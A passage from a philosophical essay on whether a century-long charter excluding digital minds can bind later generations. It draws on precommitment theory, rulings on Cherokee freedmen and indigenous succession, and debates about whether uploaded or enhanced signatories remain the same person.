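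Elster added that a society has nobody outside it to hold it to its commitments, apart from international bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. He accepted that societies sometimes do bind themselves. He thought the Hungarian constituent assembly did so knowingly in 1989–90, when it created a constitutional court with the power to strike down parliament's laws.

Rothwell argues that Elster drew the wrong conclusion. In her view, people often have real commitments that they did not impose on themselves. If she is right, a constitution may still be called a commitment of people who had no part in making it, but that wouldn't help the charter's defenders very much. They appealed to self-binding to show that the people under the rule had agreed to it. Without that agreement, they would need some other reason why those people should obey.

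In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the legal and political theorist Stephen Holmes asked why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people today. According to János Kis's *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes's answer is that a collection of individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. If people can reopen the voting procedure at every vote, they will never reach a decision. An earlier generation that fixes the procedure and makes it hard to change therefore gives later generations an ability to decide together that they would otherwise lack.

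Kis also considers objections from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Waldron argues that choosing a procedure is not precommitment in Ulysses' sense, because it doesn't rule out a particular outcome as Ulysses did. He adds that the framers and the members of a later legislature are all clear-headed people who disagree, rather than bewitched, and that nobody has a reason to treat the framers' majority as the community's true voice. In his view, a rule that delays decisions would deal with outbreaks of panic. Kis accepts that peoples differ from Ulysses in these ways, but he thinks clear-headed people may still have reason to bind themselves to one procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to produce correct decisions.

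Holmes's defence applies to only part of the charter. The voting clause does enable later people to act together, because they can't amend anything without a rule about who votes on amendments. The reserve doesn't enable them to do this, since it only fixes who gets what. The bar on amendment works against Holmes's argument, because it suspends for a century the power that the voting clause creates.

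Holmes (2012) later raised a difficulty in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism* that matters more here. Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he gave his order, but a population with no decision rules and no clear boundary between members and non-members cannot give itself an order in the same way. Before humanity can bind itself, somebody has to say who belongs to it, and the charter leaves that undefined.

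The American constitutional scholar Jed Rubenfeld goes further than Holmes in treating a people as a single agent. In *Freedom and Time* (2001) he argues that a people governs itself by making commitments and living up to them over generations, much as a person does over a life, rather than by following the majority's will at each moment. On this view the Americans of 1787 and those of today are part of one agent, and Jefferson was wrong to treat each generation as a separate nation.

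Rubenfeld's view explains how a commitment could outlive everyone who made it. But like Korsgaard's view of a single life, it seems to leave today's people able to end the commitment. Rubenfeld's idea of a lasting agent also does not by itself determine which later individuals belong to that agent, a question courts have had to answer in disputes over old treaties.

### The Cherokee freedmen

The Cherokee are a Native American people whom the US government drove from the south-east to what is now Oklahoma. Some of them owned black slaves, and in 1861 the Cherokee Nation allied itself with the slaveholding Confederacy. Judge Thomas Hogan of the US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts the aftermath in *Cherokee Nation v. Nash* (2017). After the Civil War, US commissioners insisted on new treaties that freed the slaves and provided for them. The Cherokee Nation signed its treaty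 on 19 July 1866. In Article 9 it agreed that its former slaves, known as freedmen, and free black people who lived in the Nation or returned within six months, "and their descendants, shall have all the rights of native Cherokees". The Nation amended its constitution that November to make them citizens.

Disputes began once there was money to share. In 1883 the Cherokee council voted to pay out the proceeds of a land sale only to citizens "by Cherokee blood". The principal chief, Dennis Bushyhead, vetoed the law because the treaty gave the freedmen equal rights, but the council overrode him. A federal court sided with the freedmen in 1895. By 1907 federal officials had completed a final register of citizens, which listed native Cherokees and freedmen on separate rolls. Eligibility for citizenship still depends on those rolls.

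In March 2007 Cherokee voters amended their constitution to limit citizenship to people who were Cherokee, Shawnee or Delaware by blood. This would have taken citizenship away from 2,869 descendants of freedmen. The Nation went to federal court in 2009 and argued that later Acts of Congress had modified the treaty, so the descendants no longer had a right to citizenship.

Hogan ruled against the Nation on 30 August 2017. He found that Congress had never altered Article 9, and that the descendants have a right to citizenship for as long as native Cherokees have it. The Nation had conceded that a treaty can limit its power to define its own membership, and Hogan held that under this treaty it must use that power "equally and evenhandedly" for both groups.

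The Nation's attorney general chose not to appeal, according to the law firm Hobbs Straus. The Nation's own Supreme Court went further on 22 February 2021, when Justice Shawna Baker (2021) wrote for a unanimous court in *In re Effect of Cherokee Nation v. Nash* that the words "by blood" had been void from the start, as though the voters had never passed the amendment. The freedmen's right did not come solely from the Cherokee constitution, so the Nation could not remove it by amending the constitution. Besides the treaty, Baker relied on the tribal council's 17 to 0 vote in 2009 to put the question to a federal court, on the understanding that the ruling would bind the Nation.

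No one who negotiated the 1866 treaty for either side was alive in 2007, and Jefferson's rule would have ended the treaty in 1885. Yet the two courts treated the Cherokee Nation and the United States as the parties that had signed it. The Nation had good lawyers and a strong interest in escaping the duty, but it based its case on later legislation, not on the signatories' deaths. In law at least, a group's commitment does not end just because its members have been replaced. The Nation also could not escape its duty by redefining its membership.

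In *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Grayson* (2025), the board argued before the Nation's Supreme Court that a similar treaty of 1866 contained no "words of perpetuity" such as "forever", so the Nation had kept the right to exclude freedmen later. The court answered that the treaty covers "descendants" and sets no point at which they stop counting. Unless the Nation is released from the duty or an Act of Congress ends it, the duty lasts as long as there are descendants to claim it.

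These rulings support the charter less than they might seem to, because each treaty had a second, far stronger party. Baker noted that about 70% of the Cherokee Nation's general operating fund depended on federal money, and that the US government had once suspended $33 million in housing funds over the freedmen. The Muscogee judges quoted a US Supreme Court opinion accepting that Congress has the authority to break its own treaties. The law therefore bound the weaker party more firmly than the stronger one. Under the charter, humanity would have no treaty partner, so nobody could hold it to its commitment.

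We may also agree with a rule because we like its beneficiaries, as with the Russian's peasants. If the treaty of 1866 had barred the freedmen and their descendants from citizenship, and the Cherokee had voted in 2007 to let them in, few people would want a judge to strike down that vote to uphold the Nation's older commitment. The charter resembles this hypothetical treaty because it excludes a class of minds and forbids later humans to admit them. The freedmen's case is good authority for enforcing an old promise to people who would otherwise lose their rights, but it gives little support for enforcing an old decision to keep people out.

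### A people's right to say who belongs

The opposing principle is that a people decides for itself who its members are. The leading American case is *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978). Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and had married a Navajo man. A rule the pueblo adopted in 1939 denied membership to the children of women who married outsiders but granted it to the children of men who did. Martinez's children had grown up in the pueblo and still lived there. She sued for sex discrimination under the Indian Civil Rights Act, and the US Supreme Court held that the Act did not authorise such a suit in federal court. The Court described a tribe's power to define its own membership as central to its existence as an independent political community.

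This is compatible with the freedmen rulings. Martinez's children had a strong claim to belong by any everyday standard, but no treaty supported it. A people starts with the power to define itself, and it can give up part of that power by making a promise to another party.

If humanity has a similar power, later humans could decide whether uploads are human beings. Suppose that in 2080 most people still have living bodies and declare that "human being" in the charter means a living organism. Like the "by blood" requirement, this would narrow the membership, and it would free up the shares of everyone who had uploaded. An uploaded signatory might answer, as the freedmen's descendants did, that the promise was hers before the definition changed. But her case would be harder to make, because the treaty of 1866 named the freedmen "and their descendants", while the charter says only "human beings".

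The Santa Clara principle also depends on someone already having the authority to decide who is a member. The pueblo had a council that could adopt the 1939 rule, but humanity has no such body. If uploads want a vote on whether uploads are human, nobody can settle who takes part without first answering that question.

### Succession across a border

A Canadian case shows how judges can connect a living group to a historic one without deciding that the two are identical. Richard Desautel, a US citizen who lives in Washington State, hunted in British Columbia without a licence, and the province charged him. He argued that he had a right to hunt in the traditional territory of his ancestors, the Sinixt people. Canada's constitution protects the rights of "the aboriginal peoples of Canada", but Desautel belonged to the Lakes Tribe, which is based in the United States.

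MLT Aikins' *SCC Affirms Non-Canadian Indigenous People Have Right to Hunt in Canada* reports that the trial judge found that the Lakes Tribe was a successor of the Sinixt and acquitted him. The government appealed and lost. The Supreme Court of Canada decided *R. v. Desautel* by seven votes to two on 23 April 2021. Justice Malcolm Rowe wrote for the majority that people who are neither citizens nor residents of Canada can hold these rights. He held that the phrase "aboriginal peoples of Canada" means the modern successors of the societies that occupied Canadian territory when Europeans arrived. The majority reasoned that colonisation had driven some groups out of Canada and that excluding them now "would risk perpetuating the historical injustice", according to Mondaq's *R v Desautel, 2021 SCC 17*.

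As the Supreme Court of Canada's staff explain, the majority required the group to have the particular right it claimed, as well as being a successor, and applied the same test that it applies to groups inside Canada. Justice Suzanne Côté dissented on both points. She thought groups outside the border were not peoples "of Canada", and that even if they were, Desautel had not established the continuity the test requires.

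The judges needed only a rule for who inherits and a finding of fact about who meets it, so they did not have to decide whether the Lakes Tribe is the same people as the Sinixt of two centuries ago. A rule of succession suits cases where identity is a matter of degree, because a group can inherit all of an earlier group's rights even if it has changed a great deal. It also allows for more than one successor. According to Mondaq, there are still Sinixt people in Canada, who define themselves as the Autonomous Sinixt Nation. Although two separate groups cannot both be numerically the same as one earlier group, both could be its successors, provided someone can say how they share what they inherit.

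This suggests that the charter's signatories could leave the reserve to themselves "and their successors" and then define "successor", for example by biological descent, psychological continuity, or recognition by a court. Their definition would decide whether uploads count as successors. But it would be a rule about property and votes, which people can settle by agreement without first agreeing on a theory of personal identity.

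Someone could raise a version of Côté's first objection against uploads, arguing that a person who leaves her body for a computer has crossed a border and is no longer "of" humanity. Rowe answered that the Sinixt had not chosen to leave. An upload could give a similar answer if she had been dying and had no other way to go on, but not if she had uploaded for convenience.

### What uploads change

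In all these cases old members die and new ones are born, and the group goes on. Uploading would interfere with both processes.

Under Jefferson's rule, a commitment lapses once half of the adults who made it have died. If a fraction *u* of them upload and never die, that point comes only when a share of 0.5 / (1 − *u*) of the others has died. That share is 62.5% if a fifth of the signatories upload, and about 83% if two fifths do. If more than half upload, the rule never requires the commitment to lapse.

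Even if the signatories never die, newcomers can come to outnumber them, so it would be odd to conclude that the charter stays legitimate for ever. Jefferson's model assumes a constant population, so after 19 years, when half the old voters have died, half of all voters are new. If the signatories don't die, only newcomers can change the balance. Eight billion undying signatories would keep their majority until eight billion newcomers had joined them, which would take about sixty years at today's rate of about 130 million births a year. A single digital mind whose copies all went on copying themselves would pass eight billion after 33 doublings, which might take weeks if there were enough computers to run them.

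Jefferson's premise, that the earth belongs to the living, gives no clear guidance here. The uploaded signatories would still be alive, if uploads are alive in the relevant sense, so they could say that the dead are not ruling anyone. The newcomers could say that they are worse off than any generation Jefferson had in mind, because the people who made the rules will never make way for them. The newcomers seem to have the stronger case when the rules also deny them a vote. But if newcomers can multiply in weeks, a rule that hands power to each new majority would be easy to exploit, and the drafters would have good reason to resist it. How many votes a group of copies should have is a separate problem.

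Madison's argument also depends partly on new members being born into the society. Children arrive gradually, grow up among existing members and are used to the rules by adulthood, which is why their silence can pass for assent. A copy of an uploaded signatory would arrive as an adult who remembers signing. If remembering were enough, she would have assented more clearly than any child does, but it is doubtful that remembering a promise makes it hers. Developers might be able to train an AI system that was never human to accept the charter, but assent produced in this way would count for very little.

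People could also change category during their lives. The closest Cherokee example is the amendment of November 1866, which immediately made former slaves citizens. Under the charter, by contrast, a signatory could lose her share and her vote on the day she uploads. Nations sometimes take citizenship away from existing members, but they usually have to do it openly, whereas under the charter it would happen by accident.

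The comparison with nations is also weak in two other ways. First, the judges in every dispute above were deciding which people belonged to a human group. Nobody doubted that Desautel or the freedmen's descendants were the kind of being that can hold rights, but people will dispute whether some digital minds are. Second, the charter's parties are a closed list of individuals, whereas a nation gains and loses members. Once the last of those individuals dies, a court could treat humanity as the continuing party only by reading into the charter something that its first clause leaves out.

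A nation also has no experiences apart from those of its members. If England only partly survived the Norman Conquest, no additional person suffered for it, and a lawyer can settle everything the creditor cares about by naming William as Edward's successor. An upload is different, because the signatory signed partly to protect herself. A court could settle who owns her share of the reserve by declaring the upload her successor and transferring the share to it, but before the scan destroyed her brain, she would still have reason to ask whether she would be the one who received it.

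## A signatory who is uploaded

Suppose a woman called Ruth signs the sample charter in 2026, aged 30. By 2070 she is seriously ill, and a clinic offers to upload her. That is about half a century earlier than the median forecast, but an early date keeps the example simple. Ruth wants to know whether she will wake up afterwards, while the other signatories want to know whether whoever wakes up is still one of the 8 billion parties, with a party's share, vote and obligations.

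### Three ways to upload her

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three procedures the clinic might use. The first two, destructive and gradual uploading, are the scanning and gradual replacement described earlier, and each leaves one claimant to Ruth's place in the charter. In his gradual procedure, tiny devices each learn to imitate a single neuron and then replace it. In the third, nondestructive uploading, a scanner copies the living brain without harming it. Ruth goes home, while an upload who remembers being Ruth starts running at the clinic. Chalmers did not expect such a scanner soon.

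Even so, Ruth would not survive uploading if uploads have no experiences. Some theories hold that consciousness is essentially biological, and if they are right, the upload is at best a good imitation of her. Chalmers favours functionalist theories, on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. His argument uses the gradual procedure, in which each device does exactly what its neuron did, so Ruth behaves as before and reports that she feels fine. If her consciousness disappeared suddenly, one neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. If it faded, she could at some stage have lost all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that everything looked normal. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that she stays conscious throughout.

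In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen replies to Chalmers's argument. His reply relies on a particular assumption about the holistic structure of conscious brain activity, and he considers this reliance its greatest weakness. The rest of Ruth's case assumes that Chalmers is right, because otherwise there is nobody in the computer to hold a share.

Even so, a conscious upload might not be Ruth. Chalmers points out that a molecule-for-molecule twin of his would have the same kind of experiences, but someone who killed Chalmers and spared the twin would still have killed Chalmers.

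### The argument that the upload is someone else

Chalmers's argument against survival starts from the nondestructive procedure. With Ruth in place of his own character, Dave, it runs:

1. After nondestructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.
2. If the upload is not Ruth after nondestructive uploading, it is not Ruth after destructive uploading either.
3. So after destructive uploading, the upload is not Ruth.

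The first premise fits what nearly everyone would say on the day. The woman who walks out of the clinic has Ruth's body, goes back to Ruth's house and expects to keep Ruth's savings. If the upload also asked for a share of the reserve, the other signatories would probably reply that Ruth already has one. The second premise is plausible because the upload is the same in both cases. The technicians collect the same information and run it on the same computer, and the only difference is what they do to the brain afterwards.

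An optimist can reject the second premise by adopting a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. That being is the biological Ruth if she still exists, and otherwise the upload. The drawback is that whether the upload is Ruth depends on something outside the upload. If the technicians ran the upload on Monday and destroyed the old brain on Tuesday, the upload would apparently become Ruth on Tuesday without changing.

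Rejecting the first premise initially looks worse. If the upload and the woman at home are both Ruth, they should be identical to each other, but one may have a headache while the other doesn't. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best option is to treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two. Parfit held that someone who divides is not identical to either of the resulting people, but has the relation that matters in survival with each of them. On this account, the clinic has given Ruth two continuations. Chalmers concedes that this raises the uncomfortable question of whether both have the same rights, which the charter's drafters left open.

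Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, objects to the way people usually judge such cases. The upload will be sure that the procedure worked, the person in the original body will be equally sure that it failed, and people let the second judgment override the first. The objection is fair, because each is reporting only that she feels like Ruth. But it can't show that the upload is right, since an upload that was only a good copy would be just as sure.

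### One per cent a month

The argument that Ruth survives starts from the gradual procedure. Each month the clinic replaces 1% of her brain with silicon circuits that do the same job, and after 100 months none of the biological brain is left.

1. After each monthly replacement, the patient is the same person as she was the month before.
2. If that holds for every month, the patient after 100 months is the same person as Ruth.
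3. So the fully uploaded patient is Ruth.

The second premise only applies the rule that if A is B, and B is C, then A is C. Anyone who rejects the first has to say that replacing 1% of a brain can end a person's life. If 1% seems like a lot, the clinic could replace one neuron at a time, and nobody thinks a person dies when they lose a single neuron.

The argument resembles Parfit's series of small changes that turned him into Greta Garbo, and a critic can respond with Parfit's reply that survival comes in degrees. Ruth would then die gradually over the 100 months. But Parfit's series ended with a woman who had Garbo's mind, whereas Ruth's ends with someone who has Ruth's memories, intentions and character and lacks only the original material. Chalmers adds that the matter in everyone's brain is replaced during life, so if slow replacement kills Ruth, it may be killing the rest of us too.

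Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Ruth survives when it takes 100 months, it is hard to see why she would not survive when it takes a few hours, minutes or seconds. The limit is to replace the whole brain at once, which is a form of destructive uploading. If this case is no different in principle, Ruth survives it too, which contradicts the conclusion of the earlier argument. Chalmers leans towards optimism and is reasonably confident that people would survive the gradual procedure, but he says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive one himself.

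### Whether the pace matters

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both routes, and think that gradual replacement raises the same difficulties as instant replacement. According to Olson's *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, part of their case is that uploading would leave a gap in a person's existence, and that material things cannot have such gaps. In the destructive procedure, weeks might pass between freezing the brain and starting the program, but a gap is harder to find in the gradual procedure, since Ruth could be awake and talking the whole time. Olson is also pessimistic about ordinary uploading, but he says he cannot understand their argument that gaps are impossible. He suspects that if gaps are impossible, the reason is that a material thing has to help cause its own continued existence.

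In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber (2025) uses that requirement to support optimism about the gradual route alone. In his example, a car remains the same car if mechanics replace its parts over many years. If they throw out every part overnight and build the same model from new ones, the owner gets a different car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which earlier states of a thing bring about its own later states. A new part that has worked alongside the others for a while becomes an old part and helps cause the object's later states. When every part is new at once, the old object has contributed nothing to the state of its replacement.

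He illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97 of the 100 parts are old after ten units. At five parts per unit, 85 are old, and at ten, 70 are. Replacing all the parts at once leaves none old. On Ruth's monthly schedule, at least 97% of her brain is old at every stage if circuits need three months to settle in. If the clinic instead replaced 1% a day and settling in still took 90 days, only 10% would be old at the end.

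On Weber's account, then, the gradual procedure leaves Ruth with one brain, which slowly turns from tissue into silicon, whereas the destructive procedure destroys her brain and builds another. Many philosophers think that a person survives only if whatever hardware supports her mind continues to exist. If they are right, Ruth survives the gradual procedure but not the destructive one. Weber accepts that there must then be either an exact pace of replacement at which patients start to die or a range of paces at which it is unclear whether they do. He replies that the same problem arises for cars and trees, and nobody concludes that they can survive having all their parts replaced at once.

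This gives the gradual optimist a principled reason not to follow Chalmers when he speeds up the process, though Olson had doubted that anyone could find one. This reason probably won't persuade people who think only psychology matters. Each circuit is assumed to do its neuron's job perfectly from the first second, so whether it counts as new or old makes no difference to what Ruth thinks or feels. Weber presents his case as reasonable, not conclusive, and says he would choose the gradual version himself.

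Gradual replacement also undermines a promising fix to the charter, defining "human being" as a living organism of our species. Many who think people are organisms hold that an organism can outlive its brain, and Weber points out that it might therefore survive having its brain replaced. Ruth, with a beating heart, human skin and a computer in her skull, would then be both a living human organism and a digital mind, so both of the charter's terms would fit her again. In some versions of the procedure, the new parts sit in a distant machine and communicate with her head by radio. The answer would then be different, because her thinking would move to the machine while the organism stayed behind.

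If the forecasts are right, Ruth is more likely to be uploaded from a preserved brain. She might die in 2086, aged 90, and wake as an upload in about 2125. Chalmers compares reviving the brain itself to waking from a long coma, but thinks uploading from it raises the same doubts as any other scan. The charter adds a practical difficulty, because the other human beings would have divided the reserve among fewer people when Ruth died, and four decades later somebody would be asking them to give part of it back.

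### Two uploads and one signature

If technicians can run Ruth's scan on one computer, they can run it on two. Olson uses this to attack the idea that psychological continuity is enough for survival. Both uploads would get their memories and character from Ruth in exactly the same way, so one couldn't be Ruth unless the other was too. But they can't both be her, because one person can't be two people.

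The usual reply is to add a condition that a later person is Ruth if she is psychologically continuous with Ruth and nobody else is. Olson finds this arbitrary, since Ruth would survive one upload but not two, although the second has no effect on the first. The condition also implies, bizarrely, that after a nondestructive upload the woman who walks home from the clinic is not Ruth, because two people are continuous with Ruth once the upload starts running. For all Olson knows, Martians are copying his brain now, and if so, on this theory he would cease to exist mid-sentence without anyone noticing. Under the charter, a rival could strip Ruth of her membership by secretly scanning her and running the copy for an afternoon.

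Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks that uploading can preserve a mind only if minds are abstract objects, as novels are. A novel survives the burning of its first copy if other copies exist, unlike a painting, which is lost with its canvas however good the photographs. If Ruth is like a novel, every running copy has an equal claim to be her, whichever came first. The charter's closed list of parties would then hold up quite well, since a thousand copies would still be one signatory. But Olson objects that a pattern cannot do anything or undergo real change. Ruth falls asleep and wakes up, so she is at most an instance of a pattern, and a thousand copies are a thousand instances.

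### Five answers about Ruth

Philosophers who think people are living organisms will say that a scan leaves Ruth behind, alive or dead, and that the clinic has made someone new. On the psychological view, the upload is Ruth as long as no one else is also psychologically continuous with her. The closest-continuer view also implies that the upload is Ruth after a destructive or gradual procedure, but that the biological survivor is Ruth after a nondestructive one.

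On Parfit's view, the signatories are wrong to ask whether the upload is the same person, since they already know how the clinic made her and what she is like. He thinks psychological connectedness and continuity with the original signatory matter instead. The upload has both in full on her first day, and two uploads of one signatory can each have them.

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that personal identity is largely a social construct. They separate the first-person question of whether I will go on having experiences from the third-person question of whether other people should assign Ruth's roles, rights and duties to her upload. They think social factors shape the answers to both questions and will matter more in practice than metaphysics. Their example is the Dalai Lama, whose identity passes from one body to another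 because a community recognises the successor. They disagree about how far the thesis goes. One holds that there are only beliefs about who is who, with no objective truth behind them, while the other thinks this view may miss something important.

The table shows what follows under the charter. It ignores the clause that excludes digital minds.

| View | Does the upload keep Ruth's share and vote? | Does Ruth's signature bind the upload? |
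|---|---|---|
| People are living organisms | No after a scan; possibly yes after gradual replacement inside her living body | No after a scan; possibly yes after gradual replacement inside her living body |
| Psychological continuity without competitors | Yes after the destructive or gradual procedure; after the nondestructive one, neither claimant does | Yes after the destructive or gradual procedure; after the nondestructive one, neither claimant is bound |
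| Closest continuer | Yes, unless the biological Ruth is still alive | Yes, unless the biological Ruth is still alive |
| Identity is not what matters | Yes, but she has to divide them with any other continuation | Yes, though the duty may weaken as her links to Ruth fade |
| Identity is partly a social decision | Yes, if other people and the courts accept her as Ruth | Yes, if they hold her to it, which they can decide separately |

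The social view describes well what would probably happen, but under the charter the people deciding would have money at stake. If a quarter of the signatories uploaded and the rest refused to recognise them, 6 billion people would divide a reserve meant for 8 billion, and each would get a third more. Chalmers expects friends and relatives to be convinced once they live with people who have uploaded gradually. That seems likely, but their conviction would be poor evidence that Ruth had survived, because she would seem the same to them either way.

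### Claiming the share and disowning the promise

Suppose Ruth chooses the destructive procedure. In 2075 her upload collects a signatory's share of the reserve. The same year she joins a campaign to open the reserve to AI systems by ordinary law, despite the bar on amendment. When other signatories complain, she replies that the woman who made the promise died in the scanner.

On the first three views, she contradicts herself by claiming the share and disowning the promise, because whatever makes her Ruth for one also makes her Ruth for the other. She is like Parfit's bank robber, who blames the crime on his past self but keeps the money.

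A cleverer opportunist would cite Parfit's asymmetry, on which later selves inherit a promise's benefits more easily than its burdens. If the reserve is for the signatories "and all their later selves", Ruth's upload might keep a full claim while her duty faded. This position is consistent, but it doesn't help her much in 2075. Five years after the scan, she is still as closely connected to the woman who entered the clinic as most people are to themselves five years earlier. Her links to the signing are older, but they would have weakened by about as much if she had stayed in her body. By the time her duty fades, the duties of the signatories who owe her the share will have faded too.

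The other signatories can be opportunists too. They may tell the upload that she must keep Ruth's promise because she is Ruth, but that she has no share or vote because she is a digital mind. The charter as drafted produces this result, since one clause takes away her benefits and the next keeps her subject to the bar on amendment.

### Both or neither

A rule of "both or neither" would stop these manoeuvres. An upload who takes a signatory's benefits would also take on her duties, and nobody could impose the duties on an upload while denying her the benefits. The rule is a good one for whatever depends on Ruth's signature, but it needs some qualification.

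Copying a signatory affects her duties and her share of the benefits differently. If the clinic leaves the biological Ruth alive, she and her upload can both refrain from amending the charter without disadvantaging anyone. But if both draw a full share, the other signatories get less. The obvious solution is to bind both of them fully and have them split one share equally.

"Neither" also leaves a great deal undecided. If the upload is not Ruth, she is a new adult with no property and no family, who believes that she has lost both. The charter still binds her, because the bar on amendment applies to everyone, including children who never signed. Those children are still entitled to part of the reserve as human beings, and a new upload may have similar claims, based on what any new person needs rather than on having been Ruth. Chalmers likewise supposes that the upload in his nondestructive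 case has some rights, though not the original's rights to her possessions and friends. Because the bundle that Bamford and Danaher describe has many items, a court could sensibly decide that an upload remains liable for Ruth's debts but is no longer married to Ruth's husband.

Ruth could settle part of this before the procedure by declaring that her share will pass to the upload only if the upload accepts her obligations. The upload would then be confirming her own promise if she is Ruth, or accepting a conditional gift that she may decline if she is someone else. Madison defended conditions of this kind on what one generation leaves to the next. The arrangement gives the same result on all five views, so nobody has to choose between them. But the upload may not be able to refuse if the share pays for the computer she runs on, and acceptance under that pressure is worth less. Ruth also cannot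 leave her vote to anyone, since a vote is not property, so the drafters would have to provide for the vote in the charter itself.

### How opinion divides

In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, surveyed philosophers who publish in English. It invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed the survey. One question asked whether uploading, described in PhilPapers' *Survey questions* as "brain replaced by digital emulation", is survival or death. Of the 1,017 who answered it, 54% accepted or leaned towards death, 28% accepted or leaned towards survival, and 18% gave some other answer.

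The same survey found a much closer split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter, with 40% answering that the person dies and 35% that the person survives. Some of the extra pessimism about uploading may therefore come from doubts about whether a computer can be conscious, rather than from views about identity. The comparison is rough because most respondents could skip the uploading question. The wording also didn't distinguish slow from sudden replacement, so a philosopher who agrees with Weber would have had no good answer to choose.

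A philosopher's theory of personal identity is a good predictor of whether they think the person survives. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, supporters of a psychological view favoured survival in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

People who work on preserving brains for future revival are much more hopeful. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 practitioners to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. Sixteen of them (73%) at least leaned towards calling an ideal emulation of themselves genuine revival, five leaned the other way and one was unsure. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, this is a tiny sample of people whose careers often depend on the prospect of revival. Customers may be hopeful too. In Cryosphere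 Press' *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43% of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today.

If the charter left the decision to a vote, the result would depend heavily on who took part. It would also shift over time, because people who expect to survive are more likely to upload. One practitioner in the 2025 survey said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, and that an emulated sceptic would be unhappy to learn what had happened. Courts could therefore learn little from a large population of contented uploads beyond who had volunteered.

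### A century at a thousand times human speed

Ruth's upload has so far lived at the same pace as her friends, but an upload could run faster or slower. Schneider and Mandik note in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future* that neurons peak at about 200 cycles per second, some ten million times slower than a modern processor. An upload wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because a processor needs many cycles to imitate one neuron. At the slow pace of the human-scale simulation mentioned earlier, Ruth's upload would experience the charter's 100-year bar as 10 to 18 months. At 1,000 times human speed, she would experience it as 100,000 years, about twenty times the length of recorded history.

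In the earlier example, a person keeps 80% of her remaining links to the day of signing each decade. At 1,000 times human speed, she would experience a decade in under four days. If she uploaded on the day she signed, she would fall below Parfit's threshold of one half after about eleven days, and fewer than one of her original 10,000 links would be left after five months. The opportunist who claims that her duty has faded would then be telling the truth, with more than 99 years of the term left.

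Engineers might prevent this by giving uploads memories that never decay. Ruth could then recall the signing perfectly after 100,000 years. But connectedness also includes intentions and character, and a person who kept those unchanged for so long would have learned very little from her experience.

A fast upload also diverges quickly from the original. Just after a nondestructive upload, the biological Ruth and the digital one are equally good continuations of the same woman. A fortnight later, the biological Ruth has barely changed, while a fast upload has lived for another 38 years. The case for treating them as equals is good on the first day but much weaker by the end of the month, so if a court takes a year to decide, the relevant facts will have changed since it received the case.

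Slowing down has the opposite effect. An upload could have herself paused on the day after signing and restarted in 2126. She would have lived through none of the term and would still have almost all her psychological connections to the signatory, so Parfit's reasons for thinking an old promise weakens would hardly apply to her.

If the 100 years were counted in experienced time, a fast upload would complete the term in about 37 days, and anyone rich enough could buy better hardware to be released sooner. The bar protects one document for everybody, so it has to end on a single calendar date. Whether a century is the right length depends on what the delay is for. If it is meant to let a dangerous period pass, as the crew waited until the Sirens were out of earshot, calendar time is roughly the right measure, though fast uploads could make history move faster. If it is meant to give people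 time to think, fast uploads will have had a century of thought within two months, while everyone else will still need the full hundred years.

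## A signatory who is enhanced or merged with a machine

Enhancement, unlike uploading, may not provide a clear date on which to start asking whether a signatory is still the same party. Suppose Nadia signs the sample charter in 2026, aged 30, and never has her brain scanned. In her fifties she takes treatments that sharpen her memory and reasoning, and later she gets an implant that does part of her thinking. By 2080 she still has the same body, bank account and name, but finds her old friends' conversation painfully slow. She has also come to think the charter was a mistake, and she asks the other signatories to help her end it.

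Nadia's standing, meaning her right to be one of the people who decide, does not depend on whether her new opinion is wiser than her old one. Wise or foolish, a creditor can decide whether to forgive only the debts owed to her. Similarly, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, so Nadia cannot free herself from what she owes the other signatories. She can give up what they owe her, provided she is still the person to whom they made their promise.

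Nadia's name stays on the charter's closed list of parties, but the reserve and the votes belong to "human beings". Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to go beyond present human limits, call the most enhanced people "posthumans". *Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) quotes their definition of posthumans as "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards". Nadia could therefore remain a party to the charter but lose her share and her vote. Her implant adds to the uncertainty, because part of her mind now runs on a computer and the drafters never said how large that part must be before she counts as a digital mind.

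### Whether she survives her own improvement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that someone like Nadia may lose much of what she wanted from staying alive. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defines radical enhancement as improving significant human abilities to levels far beyond what is currently possible for humans. He argues that members of one species can rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Nadia at 30 loves her friends, her work and a close game of chess, which all suit someone with roughly human powers. If she becomes vastly cleverer, she may find them as dull as most adults find noughts and crosses. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar added that radical enhancement threatens the links of autobiographical memory that tie people to their earlier lives. So even if Nadia is still the same person, she may have little left of what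 made her want to survive.

The best reply is that growing up also changes what a person cares about. A girl of six might be dismayed to hear that she will lose interest in her toys, yet nobody advises her to stay six. Agar's defenders can answer that the girl grows into a life that adults already share and can recommend to her, whereas nobody can tell Nadia what radical enhancement is like. That gives Nadia a good reason to be cautious, but it has little to do with her standing. If the girl owns a house, she still owns it at forty, even if she no longer cares about the things she kept in it.

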